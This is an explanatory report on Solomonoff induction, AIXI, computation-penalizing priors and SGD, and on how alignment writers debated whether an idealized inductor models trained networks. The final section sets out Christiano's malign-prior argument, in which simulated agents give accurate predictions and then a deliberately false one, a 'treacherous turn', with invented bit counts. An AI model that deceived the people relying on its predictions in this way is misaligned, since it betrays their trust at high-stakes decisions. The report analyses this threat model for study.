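# How Solomonoff Induction and AIXI Became a Model of Neural Network Training in AI Alignment Writing

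## Background on Solomonoff induction, AIXI and neural network training

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as data come in. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published the idea in 1964. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. It predicts the results of its possible actions by Solomonoff's method and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either one exactly.

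Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, at first used Solomonoff induction and AIXI as stand-ins for very capable AI. Later they applied parts of the same picture to neural networks, which underlie nearly all current AI. In this later use, a trained network is treated as roughly what a perfect learner would select, which is the simplest of all programs that fit the training data. This report calls that view the idealized-inductor picture. Its critics start from how engineers actually train networks and doubt that the ideal reveals much about the result.

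### Programs as hypotheses

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine meant to compute anything a person can work out by following fixed rules. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes it as having an endless tape divided into cells, each of which is blank or holds a 0 or a 1. A head scans one cell at a time. Based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a finite list of rules determines whether the head writes something or moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. If no rule covers the situation, the machine halts. Different lists of rules make different machines, such as one that adds numbers or one that sorts them.

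A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. It takes as input a coded description of the other machine, followed by that machine's own input, and then does what that machine would have done. A laptop is similar, except that its memory is limited. The same hardware can act as a calculator or a chess opponent, depending on the program. Many quite different systems have this ability, and Bédard's list of them includes Python, Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft.

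Now feed such a machine random bits. The version that Solomonoff's theory needs, which Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe, reads its input in one direction only and can never take back a symbol it has printed. Someone flips a fair coin for every cell of the input tape and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Most of these inputs produce nothing of interest. Now and then, though, the coin spells out a working program, and it hits on a short one far more often than on a long one. A particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L), because each of its L bits has to come out right. The probability that the machine's output begins with a given string x is therefore a sum over all the programs that would print it:

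M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The weights 2^(−L) are called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior, and people often use the same names for M itself. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next, given x so far, is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

In its first form the sum was infinite, as Bédard shows, because any padding that the machine ignores can be added to a program that prints x, and each result counts as a new program. There are 2^n paddings of n bits, each with a weight of 2^(−n), so every length of padding adds the same amount to the sum. Counting only the bits that the machine has to read makes the sum finite, because no counted program is then the beginning of another, and the weights add up to at most 1.

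Suppose the data are twenty bits, 01 repeated ten times, and the predictor considers only two programs. Program A is 30 bits long and prints 01 for ever. Program B is 40 bits long and prints 01 ten times, then only 1s; its extra 10 bits encode the switch and when it happens. A has weight 2^(−30) and B has weight 2^(−40), so the odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. Both programs fit the data perfectly, so the data don't change these odds. A prints 0 as the next bit and B prints 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next bit is 1, A is ruled out and B gets all the weight.

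Solomonoff induction keeps every program that still fits the data and takes a weighted average of their forecasts, rather than choosing one program. "The simplest program that fits" is usually fair shorthand for this because the shortest program dominates the average, according to Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. But a hypothesis can also gain weight from the number of programs that express it. Leon Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that exponentially many long programs may express the same hypothesis, with no guarantee that a short one exists. Similarly, many settings of a neural network's weights can compute the same function.

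### What the theory guarantees

The central result is an upper bound on the predictor's total error. The first case is a deterministic source whose output can be generated by a program of K bits. The error at each step is one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. Added up over all time, these errors total at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693, however long the sequence runs.

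The proof is short. The true program is one of the terms in M, so M gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). That probability is also the product of the probabilities p that the predictor gave to each correct symbol. Taking negative logarithms shows that the values of −ln(p) sum to at most K ln 2. Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln(p), the shortfalls also sum to at most K ln 2.

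In 1978, Solomonoff extended the result to random sources. For a source μ, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones stays below K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. The theorem assumes only that some program can compute μ. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption because every physical theory in use satisfies it, provided one allows a source of random bits.

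As Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge, the bound applies to the total error and not to any single prediction. The errors may come early or late, and on trivial or important symbols. Philosophers have also asked whether a universal prediction method can exist. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) takes up this question, starting from a proof by Hilary Putnam.

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For two suitable universal machines, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Bédard's proof uses an interpreter, so that a program for the first machine can consist of a description of the second machine followed by a program written for the second machine. The description adds the same number of bits for every string.

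A constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal when comparing the weights of two particular hypotheses. A constant of c bits becomes a factor of 2^c in the weights, so a change of machine that shifts relative lengths by a little over 10 bits could overturn A's lead of 1,024 to 1. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter call such machines pathological and assume a "natural" one instead, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. A claim that one hypothesis is simpler than another is therefore incomplete unless the language is specified.

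Finally, no computer can calculate M exactly. Doing so would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x, and some programs run for ever without printing anything. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs halt. If there were one, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program. One can estimate M(x) by running all programs side by side for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but Lang notes that one cannot always know how close it is.

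### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

Decision theory already prescribes what an agent should do when it knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, obtained AIXI by letting Solomonoff induction supply those probabilities. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. This continues up to a final cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line:

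aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−length(q))

where q ranges over the programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, and U is the universal machine.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a hypothesis about the environment, in the form of a program that prints exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each program is weighted by the universal prior. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that contradict what has already happened. The sum is the weight of one complete history, which consists of the actual past and one imagined future.

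The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward collected in that future. The alternating sums and maxima to its left represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each max represents the agent choosing its best action at that later point, given what it has seen by then. The arg max at the front selects the present action that begins the best plan.

An improbable hypothesis can decide AIXI's action if enough reward depends on it. Suppose that one cycle remains and two programs still fit the past, with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the simpler one. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 if the simpler program is correct, and pressing the right button gives 500 if the other is correct. Otherwise, the reward is 0. Weighted by the odds, left scores 1,024 and right scores 500, so AIXI presses left. If the 500 were 2,000, it would press right.

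AIXI is uncomputable because M is. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can converge on its action in the limit, but practical systems have to approximate it. The strongest approximation he reports, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the standard sense in which AIXI is optimal, which is that it maximizes expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior as weights. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, uses the same average, so AIXI gets the highest score by definition. Calling it the most intelligent possible agent therefore depends on accepting that measure.

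The choice of machine also does more harm to AIXI than to a predictor, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites an example by Jan Leike and Hutter, the "dogmatic prior". Under this version of the universal prior, AIXI starts strongly convinced that any departure from an arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. It may then never depart from the policy, and so never discover that this belief is false.

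### Priors that charge for computation

The universal prior charges for length and for nothing else. A 30-bit program that needs a trillion years to print its first symbol counts as much as a 30-bit program that prints at once. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber defined in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), charges for time as well. He postulated that all the strings that take longer than time t to compute should together receive a probability inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues study a close variant with a simpler formula:

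S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x), over programs p that print x in time t(p, x)

Each doubling of the running time lowers a program's weight as much as one extra bit of length. In the earlier example, program A would lose its lead over B if it took 1,024 times as long. Schmidhuber's version equals, up to a constant factor, the same sum with 2^(−2 × length(p)) in the numerator, which counts length twice, so A would have to be about a million times slower than B to lose its lead. Both versions still strongly favour short programs, because only an extreme difference in running time outweighs even a modest difference in length.

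These priors sacrifice some accuracy to be computable, but they are hardly practical. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time and theirs takes doubly exponential time. On a deterministic sequence that a fast program can generate, the number of errors with their prior grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length, while the number with Solomonoff's prior stays bounded. Schmidhuber suggested in *The New AI* that AIXI could use the speed prior in place of M.

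A circuit prior penalizes computation more directly, by giving a function more weight the fewer logic gates its smallest circuit has. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of these gates through which signals pass once, from input to output, with no loops. A short program can tell whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s by looping through the string and flipping a single bit of memory at each 1. A circuit for the same task can't loop, so it needs 999,999 gates if each gate combines two bits. A hypothesis that gets high weight under the universal prior because a few lines of code set off an enormous calculation can therefore get very little weight under a circuit prior.

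### How stochastic gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which are unrelated to the weights that a prior gives to hypotheses. The input is a list of numbers. A layer multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed operation such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes its output to the next layer. Before training starts, engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and their connections. Training usually changes only the weights.

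The weights start at random values. At each step, the training program runs the network on a small random batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers and finds, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with a new batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. "Stochastic" refers to the random batches, and "gradient" refers to the list of slopes that backpropagation computes, one for each weight. Modern variants rescale the steps but use the same kind of local information.

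Gradient descent on a single weight can be worked out by hand. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, and the only example has input 2 and correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so w should increase. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3. The procedure never lists possible values of w and compares them.

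The same holds with billions of weights. SGD uses only the current setting and the slopes around it, not a list of hypotheses, so a much better setting far away has no influence on the next step. For example, if a unit replaces negative totals with zero and gets a negative total on every training example, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then make no difference to the loss, so SGD leaves those weights where they are, however useful the unit could be with other values. Large networks usually reach a low loss despite such obstacles, but many different settings reach it, and they can disagree on inputs outside the training data. Which one SGD reaches may depend on the architecture, the random start, the step size and the order of the examples. Researchers call this tendency to reach some settings rather than others the inductive bias of the training method.

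Computation is also limited. In a standard network, each pass from input to output takes a fixed number of operations in a fixed number of layers, so a network with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of calculation and stops. A language model can partly get around this by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, since it runs another pass for every new piece of text. Even so, the computation in each training step has a known limit, while the sum that defines M includes programs with no limit on their running time.

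Lang sees a possible connection between the two. Random starting weights in a network resemble random bits on the tape of a universal machine. The analogy might become quite close, but that depends mostly on whether gradient descent turns out to be similar to Bayesian updating.

### Three claims in the idealized-inductor picture

Applied to neural networks, the idealized-inductor picture combines three claims that can be true or false independently. The program claim is that the candidates are programs and, in its full version, that they include all programs. Solomonoff induction satisfies the full version by construction, but a fixed architecture does not, because it has finitely many weights and a bounded number of steps per pass. Many arguments need only a weaker claim. For example, the worry that a network might carry out a particular algorithm requires only that some setting of the weights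 implements that algorithm.

The simplicity claim is that training gives more weight to simpler functions among those that fit the data equally well. The claim needs to specify a measure of simplicity, because program length, running time and circuit size can rank the same two functions differently. Experiments would have to show whether SGD has such a bias, and by which measure. Finding the bias under one measure would not necessarily mean it exists under another.

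Another claim, the search claim, is that training finds the best candidate wherever it lies. Solomonoff induction does this because it weighs every program at once. SGD moves in small steps from a random start, so it could favour simple functions among those it can reach and still miss a simpler one that no downhill path leads to. If someone argues that a network will have some property because the simplest program that fits the data has it, the argument depends on both the search claim and the simplicity claim. Arguing that training could produce such a network requires only a setting of the weights with that property and a path by which SGD might reach it.

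## AIXI as the model of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took up Solomonoff induction and AIXI years before alignment researchers applied them to neural networks. Its staff worried about machines more intelligent than any human. They had no such machines to work with, as the institute's director Nate Soares acknowledged in *MIRI's Approach*, so they studied a mathematical ideal instead.

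Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the people around them used AIXI in three ways: as a standard of ideal reasoning against which people can measure their own, as a counterexample to the claim that any extremely intelligent agent would be safe, and as a forecast of what real AI systems will be like. A standard can be sound even if nothing ever comes near it, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but a forecast needs some reason to think that real systems will resemble AIXI.

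### Which texts use the ideal in which way

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that makes an argument, presents both the standard and the forecast. Its author, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, the flickering stops for ten years, then resumes with a similar message. Within a few messages, physicists work out that they are seeing pictures of a world with five dimensions of space, and they know much of its physics. The senders are slow, rather dim beings who are running humanity as a simulation, and humanity gains power over their world within three of the senders' days.

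Yudkowsky was answering people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data. He agrees that a limit exists, since a single bit, for example, can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he uses Solomonoff induction as the standard for where that limit lies, which puts it far beyond anything his fictional physicists achieve. He then forecasts that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

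The limit on what any reasoner could extract from data doesn't support the forecast, because a particular machine may fall far short of it. Three frames of high-resolution video hold about 200 million bits, but few bear on relativity. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton amount to less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. That is trivially true of Solomonoff induction, which gives every computable hypothesis some weight before the first frame arrives, but it is a bold guess about a machine that has to come up with its own hypotheses, and the mathematics of Solomonoff induction provides no evidence for it. Yudkowsky was inclined to bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never use its data anywhere near efficiently.

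His later introduction to the theory, *Solomonoff induction*, keeps more closely to the standard. It was published on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, and is a dialogue between Blaine, an enthusiast, and Ashley, a sceptical computer scientist. Blaine calls the method a gold standard because its total error is bounded. He points out that the mixture contains every computable predictor, including an exact copy of the mathematician Terence Tao. Ashley asks for the prior probability that Canada will invade the United States. Blaine replies that the theory fixes a number, given a choice of universal machine, but gives no way to approximate it. He concedes that nobody uses the method in modern machine learning, but says people can take general lessons from it. One is that a reasoner with unlimited computing power never expects more data to make its predictions worse, so if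 forgetting helps, the reason must be limited computation.

In his 2015 Arbital article on AIXI, Yudkowsky calls it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", by analogy with the idealized objects of introductory physics, and a recipe for an evil superintelligence in one page of Python code. He uses it to illustrate several ideas, including the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. AIXI is a counterexample to the view that greater intelligence leads to better goals. It predicts and plans as well as possible, but its goal is a number supplied from outside. In *Unbounded analysis*, another Arbital article, Yudkowsky calls Hutter's proposal a watershed for alignment theory, partly because it let people describe a misaligned agent in exact terms for the first time. The counterexample doesn't require real AI to resemble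 AIXI, but it also doesn't show how likely a real system is to be misaligned.

Hutter predicted in 2005 that algorithms approximating Kolmogorov complexity or Solomonoff's prior would solve the overwhelming majority of real machine learning tasks, and he counted neural networks with a complexity penalty among these algorithms. MIRI's writers disagreed. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, Yudkowsky considered attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction a dead end. Much of the difficulty of intelligence lies in computing things efficiently, and Yudkowsky doubted that such attempts would find efficient ways to reason. Hutter's prediction is closer to the idealized-inductor picture of neural networks than Yudkowsky's view was.

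### Unbounded analysis and the example of chess

MIRI's researchers had a reason to study AIXI that did not depend on anyone building an approximation of it. Yudkowsky called their approach the methodology of unbounded analysis. He argued that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem is. The first task is therefore to find a solution that ignores limits on computing power, and efficiency can come later.

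His example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. He based this partly on the belief that no machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in algebra, does not follow necessarily from what came before. Poe had noticed the real difficulty, the number of possible continuations, but it didn't occur to him that a machine could go through them one by one.

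Claude Shannon described how to do that in 1950. A program could follow every possible line of play to its end and mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It would then work backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The tree of moves is finite because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon also described a version that a real computer might manage, which looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. Another 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By then programmers had discovered alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Yudkowsky accepts that the gap was long and that closing it took new ideas, but he argues that Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what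 work a chess program had to do.

Yudkowsky regarded AIXI as a comparable solution for an agent whose mind the world cannot affect. He wrote that nobody had a solution, even with unlimited computing power, for an agent that can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head. MIRI concentrated on gaps of this kind, including the tiling agents problem of how an agent that builds a successor could justifiably trust it to keep the original agent's goals.

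Yudkowsky also listed ways the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose may survive. A theorist may write down a symbol for something that nobody knows how to compute, such as "the ideal goodness of a chess move", and mistake it for a solution. They can also easily simplify away the confusing part of a problem. In the tiling problem, for example, assuming that the agent simulates its successor exactly requires the agent to be larger than its successor, which removes the question of how to trust a more capable one. A theorist can also hide the difficulty in a leftover term, by keeping AIXI and adding "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own hardware" without any way to calculate it. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign if a paper was very easy to write.

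When MIRI reposted the dialogue on the forum LessWrong as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), some readers thought the chess comparison was too favorable to Solomonoff induction. The commenter gjm pointed out that Shannon's full search is finite, and that Shannon could have built hardware to run a weak version of the shortened search, whereas Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation. gjm argued that restricting it to programs below some length doesn't help much, because any limit loose enough to be useful would still require more computation than a computer the size of the observable universe could perform. Another commenter, John Maxwell, compared the method to sorting a list by trying every order until one is sorted, which for ten items means up to 3,628,800 orders. A third reader replied that even this is a big advance on not knowing how to sort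 at all.

Maxwell and the reader who answered him can both be right. Sorting a list by trying every order specifies the task exactly, which is the goal of unbounded analysis. But someone who knew only that method would have a poor idea of how a fast sorting program works. For the same reason, an exact definition of ideal prediction is weak evidence about what goes on inside an efficient predictor.

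### The boundary between AIXI and its world

The earliest sustained criticism of AIXI within this community came from MIRI's own staff, who objected to it as an ideal rather than to the computation it would require. In *The Problem with AIXI*, part of a series he wrote around 2014, Bensinger called AIXI one of the most productive pieces of "exploratory engineering" of recent years but argued that it was the wrong ideal for any physical agent. In Hutter's formula, the hypotheses describe only how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and none of them includes the computation that chooses those actions. Bensinger called this feature Cartesianism, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. According to the LessWrong Wiki's summary, only sensory bits and action bits can cross the barrier between agent and environment, whereas a real machine's surroundings can affect it in other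 ways.

Bensinger's best-known example is an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. All its hypotheses predict further observations, so it can't represent its own death. Adding programs that stop would help little, because a program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra bits to encode that instruction, and an agent that has survived so far has no evidence for it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the odds against it are about a million to one. Bensinger also considers raising AIXI in a safe environment, as parents do with a toddler, until it has learned about its own hardware. He objects that AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

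Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, has the same problem because it considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, and it is itself longer than l bits. It would also be too slow to use, since the time for each decision grows as t × 2^l, which exceeds 10^300 steps when l is 1,000.

The anvil story is easier to dispute than the general objection. A program that simulates physics could include the wires to AIXI's sensors and predict that they will go dead and no more reward will arrive, which would give AIXI a reason to avoid anvils. But the simulation couldn't work out AIXI's next action from the simulated hardware, because in the formula actions always come from outside. AIXI would also keep planning as a perfect reasoner even if the damage was to the part of the machine that reasons.

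Soares tried to make the problem concrete in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. He used Botworld, a simulated world in which the programs that control robots are objects in the world, and described a game that a robot can win only by changing its own program. AIXItl fails if its output only moves the robot. A commenter proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine and treating each output as a complete new program for the robot. The programs would use a language in which every program halts, and each would end by reloading AIXItl from a protected backup. This seems to work in the game, but only because an engineer has decided in advance what the agent may alter. A specialist on AIXI rejected the criticism more broadly, arguing that an agent doesn't have to be among its own hypotheses to do well, and that the critics had confused guarantees about prediction with claims about an agent.

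In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant turned the objection into a research programme. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. They call AIXI "a bit of a foil", but also an inspiration, because they want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold even one complete and accurate model of it.

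Even choosing is hard to define for her. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and knows her own program well enough to be certain she will take the $5. To evaluate the $10 in the usual way, she must calculate what happens given that she takes it. That means dividing by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. Some agents that reason by logical proof do worse. Such an agent can prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, and then take the $5 for that reason. The statement it proved is true only because it never takes the $10.

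Wyeth and Hutter later took up this criticism in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which states the alleged failures precisely, proves that they occur and reviews attempts to fix them with variants of AIXI. The objection matters less for neural networks than its prominence suggests, because it concerns whether AIXI is the right ideal for an agent that can alter itself or suffer damage. A network that learns to predict text from a fixed dataset is in a position much like Alexei's, and the boundary between agent and environment doesn't affect whether SGD favours simple programs.

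### Ideal reasoners and actual thinking

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a more general doubt, which does extend to neural networks. In 2018 he used the name "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which intelligence is like momentum, a quantity that simple equations describe exactly. He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is essential to understanding biology, but specifying an organism's fitness requires describing most of the organism and its surroundings. He said the underlying disagreement was about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence.

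Several people disputed the comparison in their replies. They argued that biologists do model evolution mathematically, and that people built engines before they had thermodynamics, so the current untidiness of machine learning doesn't rule out a theory of it. Demski said the question wasn't decisive for him. He worked on the foundations of agency because he was still confused about agency, and he didn't need to believe in one true form of rationality to do so. Ngo has since come to hold something close to the view he had criticized.

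*Against Strong Bayesianism*, which Ngo published in 2020, makes a more specific argument. Strong Bayesianism is the view that updating probabilities by Bayes' rule is the ideal that all good reasoning approximates. Ngo asks the reader to imagine a machine that consists only of a huge table listing the best action for every series of inputs up to a million years long. It is a version of Blockhead, a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. The machine would act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would teach nobody how thinking works, because it only looks things up. Ngo argues that a Solomonoff inductor isn't thinking either. It simulates every possible universe and discards those that don't match the data, which he considers a different activity from reasoning, even if the two give the same answers when resources are infinite.

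One commenter compared the inductor to Carnot's ideal engine, which sets the maximum efficiency for any heat engine. Knowing the ideal doesn't by itself improve a real engine, but it can sometimes help people see where a real engine, or a human mind, falls short. This is a fair defence of the ideal as a standard, but it doesn't support the forecast, because people can learn very little about the parts of a diesel engine from Carnot's. Many claims about neural networks concern their parts, such as whether a network contains a search procedure or a goal, and showing that the network's answers match the ideal's isn't enough to support those claims.

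### Rationality as search

The blogger nostalgebraist reached a similar conclusion more formally in *When Does Rationality-as-Search Have Nontrivial Implications?* (2018). He observes that many theories of ideal reasoning start with a set S of strategies that an agent could carry out, then define a rule R that finds the strategies in S that have performed best and follows them. R does about as well as any strategy in S, but is usually not in S itself. In Solomonoff's case, S contains the computable predictors, and R is the uncomputable mixture of them all.

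Any agent that someone builds is a single computable strategy, one member of S. It may average over several models and penalize complicated ones, but it does so within that one strategy. The ideal's only further advantage is that it does these things uncomputably. nostalgebraist therefore objects to the claim that a good practical method approximates the ideal. A grandmaster will often make the move that would result from the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight their moves by past performance", but she isn't following that rule even roughly. He adds that nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian first principles, although many machine learning techniques can be described in Bayesian terms afterwards.

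nostalgebraist first made the argument in the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, a post from the series behind Demski and Garrabrant's article. A reader answered with Shannon's example. Searching the whole tree of chess moves is impossible, but searching a few moves deep and estimating the rest works well, so a shortened ideal can be a good method. nostalgebraist replied that you can't tell from the ideal which shortened versions will work. He compared them to series for π, where ten terms of the Leibniz series give 3.04 and ten terms of a faster series give 3.1415926. Both sums approximate the same number, so the difference in accuracy must come from the series.

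Another reader corrected the mathematics by pointing out that the Solomonoff prior is itself a member of the wider class of predictors it is compared with. Programs can approximate every predictor in this class from below, and the Solomonoff prior does at least as well as any of the others, up to a constant factor. Others pointed to a version of AIXI that can reason about agents as powerful as itself. nostalgebraist welcomed that work as relevant, but noted that it can show why such an AIXI is well designed and not why a real robot is well or badly designed.

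These corrections don't refute his main point. Anyone who says that a trained network approximates Solomonoff induction needs to identify a mechanism, such as a measurable tendency of SGD to prefer functions with short descriptions, because every good predictor resembles Solomonoff induction in its predictions. Such a mechanism could exist, since training searches through many settings of the weights.

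### Later work from the ideal

Hutter's group still develops AIXI, and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has built a research programme that starts from the defects MIRI's writers identified. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, covers the part she published with Alexander Appel. Infra-Bayesianism replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. A hypothesis can then leave most of the world undescribed, which helps an agent that is smaller than its world. "Physicalism" refers to hypotheses about the physical universe and the computations that take place in it, so the agent can treat its own computation as one of them. Kosoy also wants to replace the universal prior with one that accounts for how much computation a hypothesis requires,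 and she treats the version that ignores this as a toy model.

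## Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign

Because the universal prior ignores running time, a program of a few hundred bits counts as simple even if it simulates a universe for billions of years. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes the prior dangerous to rely on. Some of the simulated universes would contain intelligent beings, and those beings could gain control of predictions that people elsewhere make with the prior. Alignment researchers call a prior malign if much of its weight falls on hypotheses of this kind.

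Christiano was writing about Solomonoff induction, not neural networks, but his post gave alignment writers an early, detailed story in which the hypothesis that best fits the data contains agents with their own goals. Some critics later traced the fear of scheming AI back to his post.

### From a simple universe to a false prediction

In Christiano's example, engineers build a camera for an AI, record the bits it produces, and use the universal prior to predict the next ones. They base decisions worth a lot of money on these predictions. They hope the predictions will come from a program that simulates our universe and reads out the camera's signal. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but the program also has to pick out this camera from everything else that exists. It has to find the Earth, follow the camera as it moves through space, and turn the state of its sensor into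 0s and 1s. Those instructions are long because nothing in physics marks the camera as special.

Other programs simulate universes with simpler laws. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could simulate worlds rich enough for life. Given enough time, that life may spread until intelligent beings control most of their universe. Each program also needs a rule for turning its universe into output, such as printing the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.

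The inhabitants can't see this rule, but over a very long time they might work out their own physics and notice that it is unusually simple when written in certain programming languages. They could infer that anyone using a universal prior based on one of those languages gives their universe a lot of weight. They could then list the simplest ways of reading bits out of their universe and take control of the few places those bits come from.

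Next they would look for people in other universes who use the prior to make important decisions, and work out what data those people are feeding it. If they settle on the camera, they print exactly what it records, which gives the predictor no evidence against their program. When a decision they care about comes up, they print something false. Christiano called this step the treacherous turn.

Christiano's argument doesn't require such manipulation to be likely. If one civilization in a thousand attempts it, the effect on the prior is the same as adding 10 bits of program length, since 2^10 is about 1,000. He believed that such manipulators probably make up the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses it for an important decision.

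### The accounting in bits

Whether the manipulators win depends on how many bits their program takes in total, compared with the honest one. A choice that the inhabitants make with probability 1 in 2^n adds n bits to the total, just as n bits of code would. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| What the bits pay for | Honest program | Manipulated program |
|---|---|---|
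| Laws and starting state of the simulated universe | 100 | 30 |
| Rule for reading out the bits | 200 | 20 |
| Inhabitants decide to manipulate the prior | none | 10 |
| Inhabitants choose this camera as the target | none | 220 |
| Total | 300 | 280 |

Both programs have to single out the camera's data. The honest program uses all 300 of its bits for this, because it has to distinguish the camera from every speck of dust that a program could read bits from. The inhabitants ignore the dust and consider only data that feed important decisions. If those data make up one part in 2^80 of all the possibilities, weighted by simplicity, picking out the camera takes 220 bits instead of 300. The 80 bits saved are more than the 60 needed to specify their universe, its output rule and their decision to take part. Christiano called this saving the anthropic update.

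The 20-bit difference gives odds of 2^20, or 1,048,576 to 1, in favor of the manipulated program. Those odds hold until the treacherous turn, when the manipulated program prints 1 and the honest one prints 0. The predictor therefore gives 1 a probability of about 99.9999%. The camera then records a 0, which eliminates the manipulated program, but by then someone has already made the decision.

Solomonoff's bound on total error allows this. It limits the total to the length of the honest program, 300 bits. An error at odds of a million to one uses about 20 bits, so at most 15 errors of that size can occur, but one may be enough if the decision is irreversible.

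Different numbers can favor the honest program. If important data made up one part in 2^40 instead, the manipulated program would take 320 bits to specify and would have about a millionth of the honest program's weight. Christiano guessed that the manipulators' overhead was only 20 to 30 bits, but nobody has measured any of these quantities.

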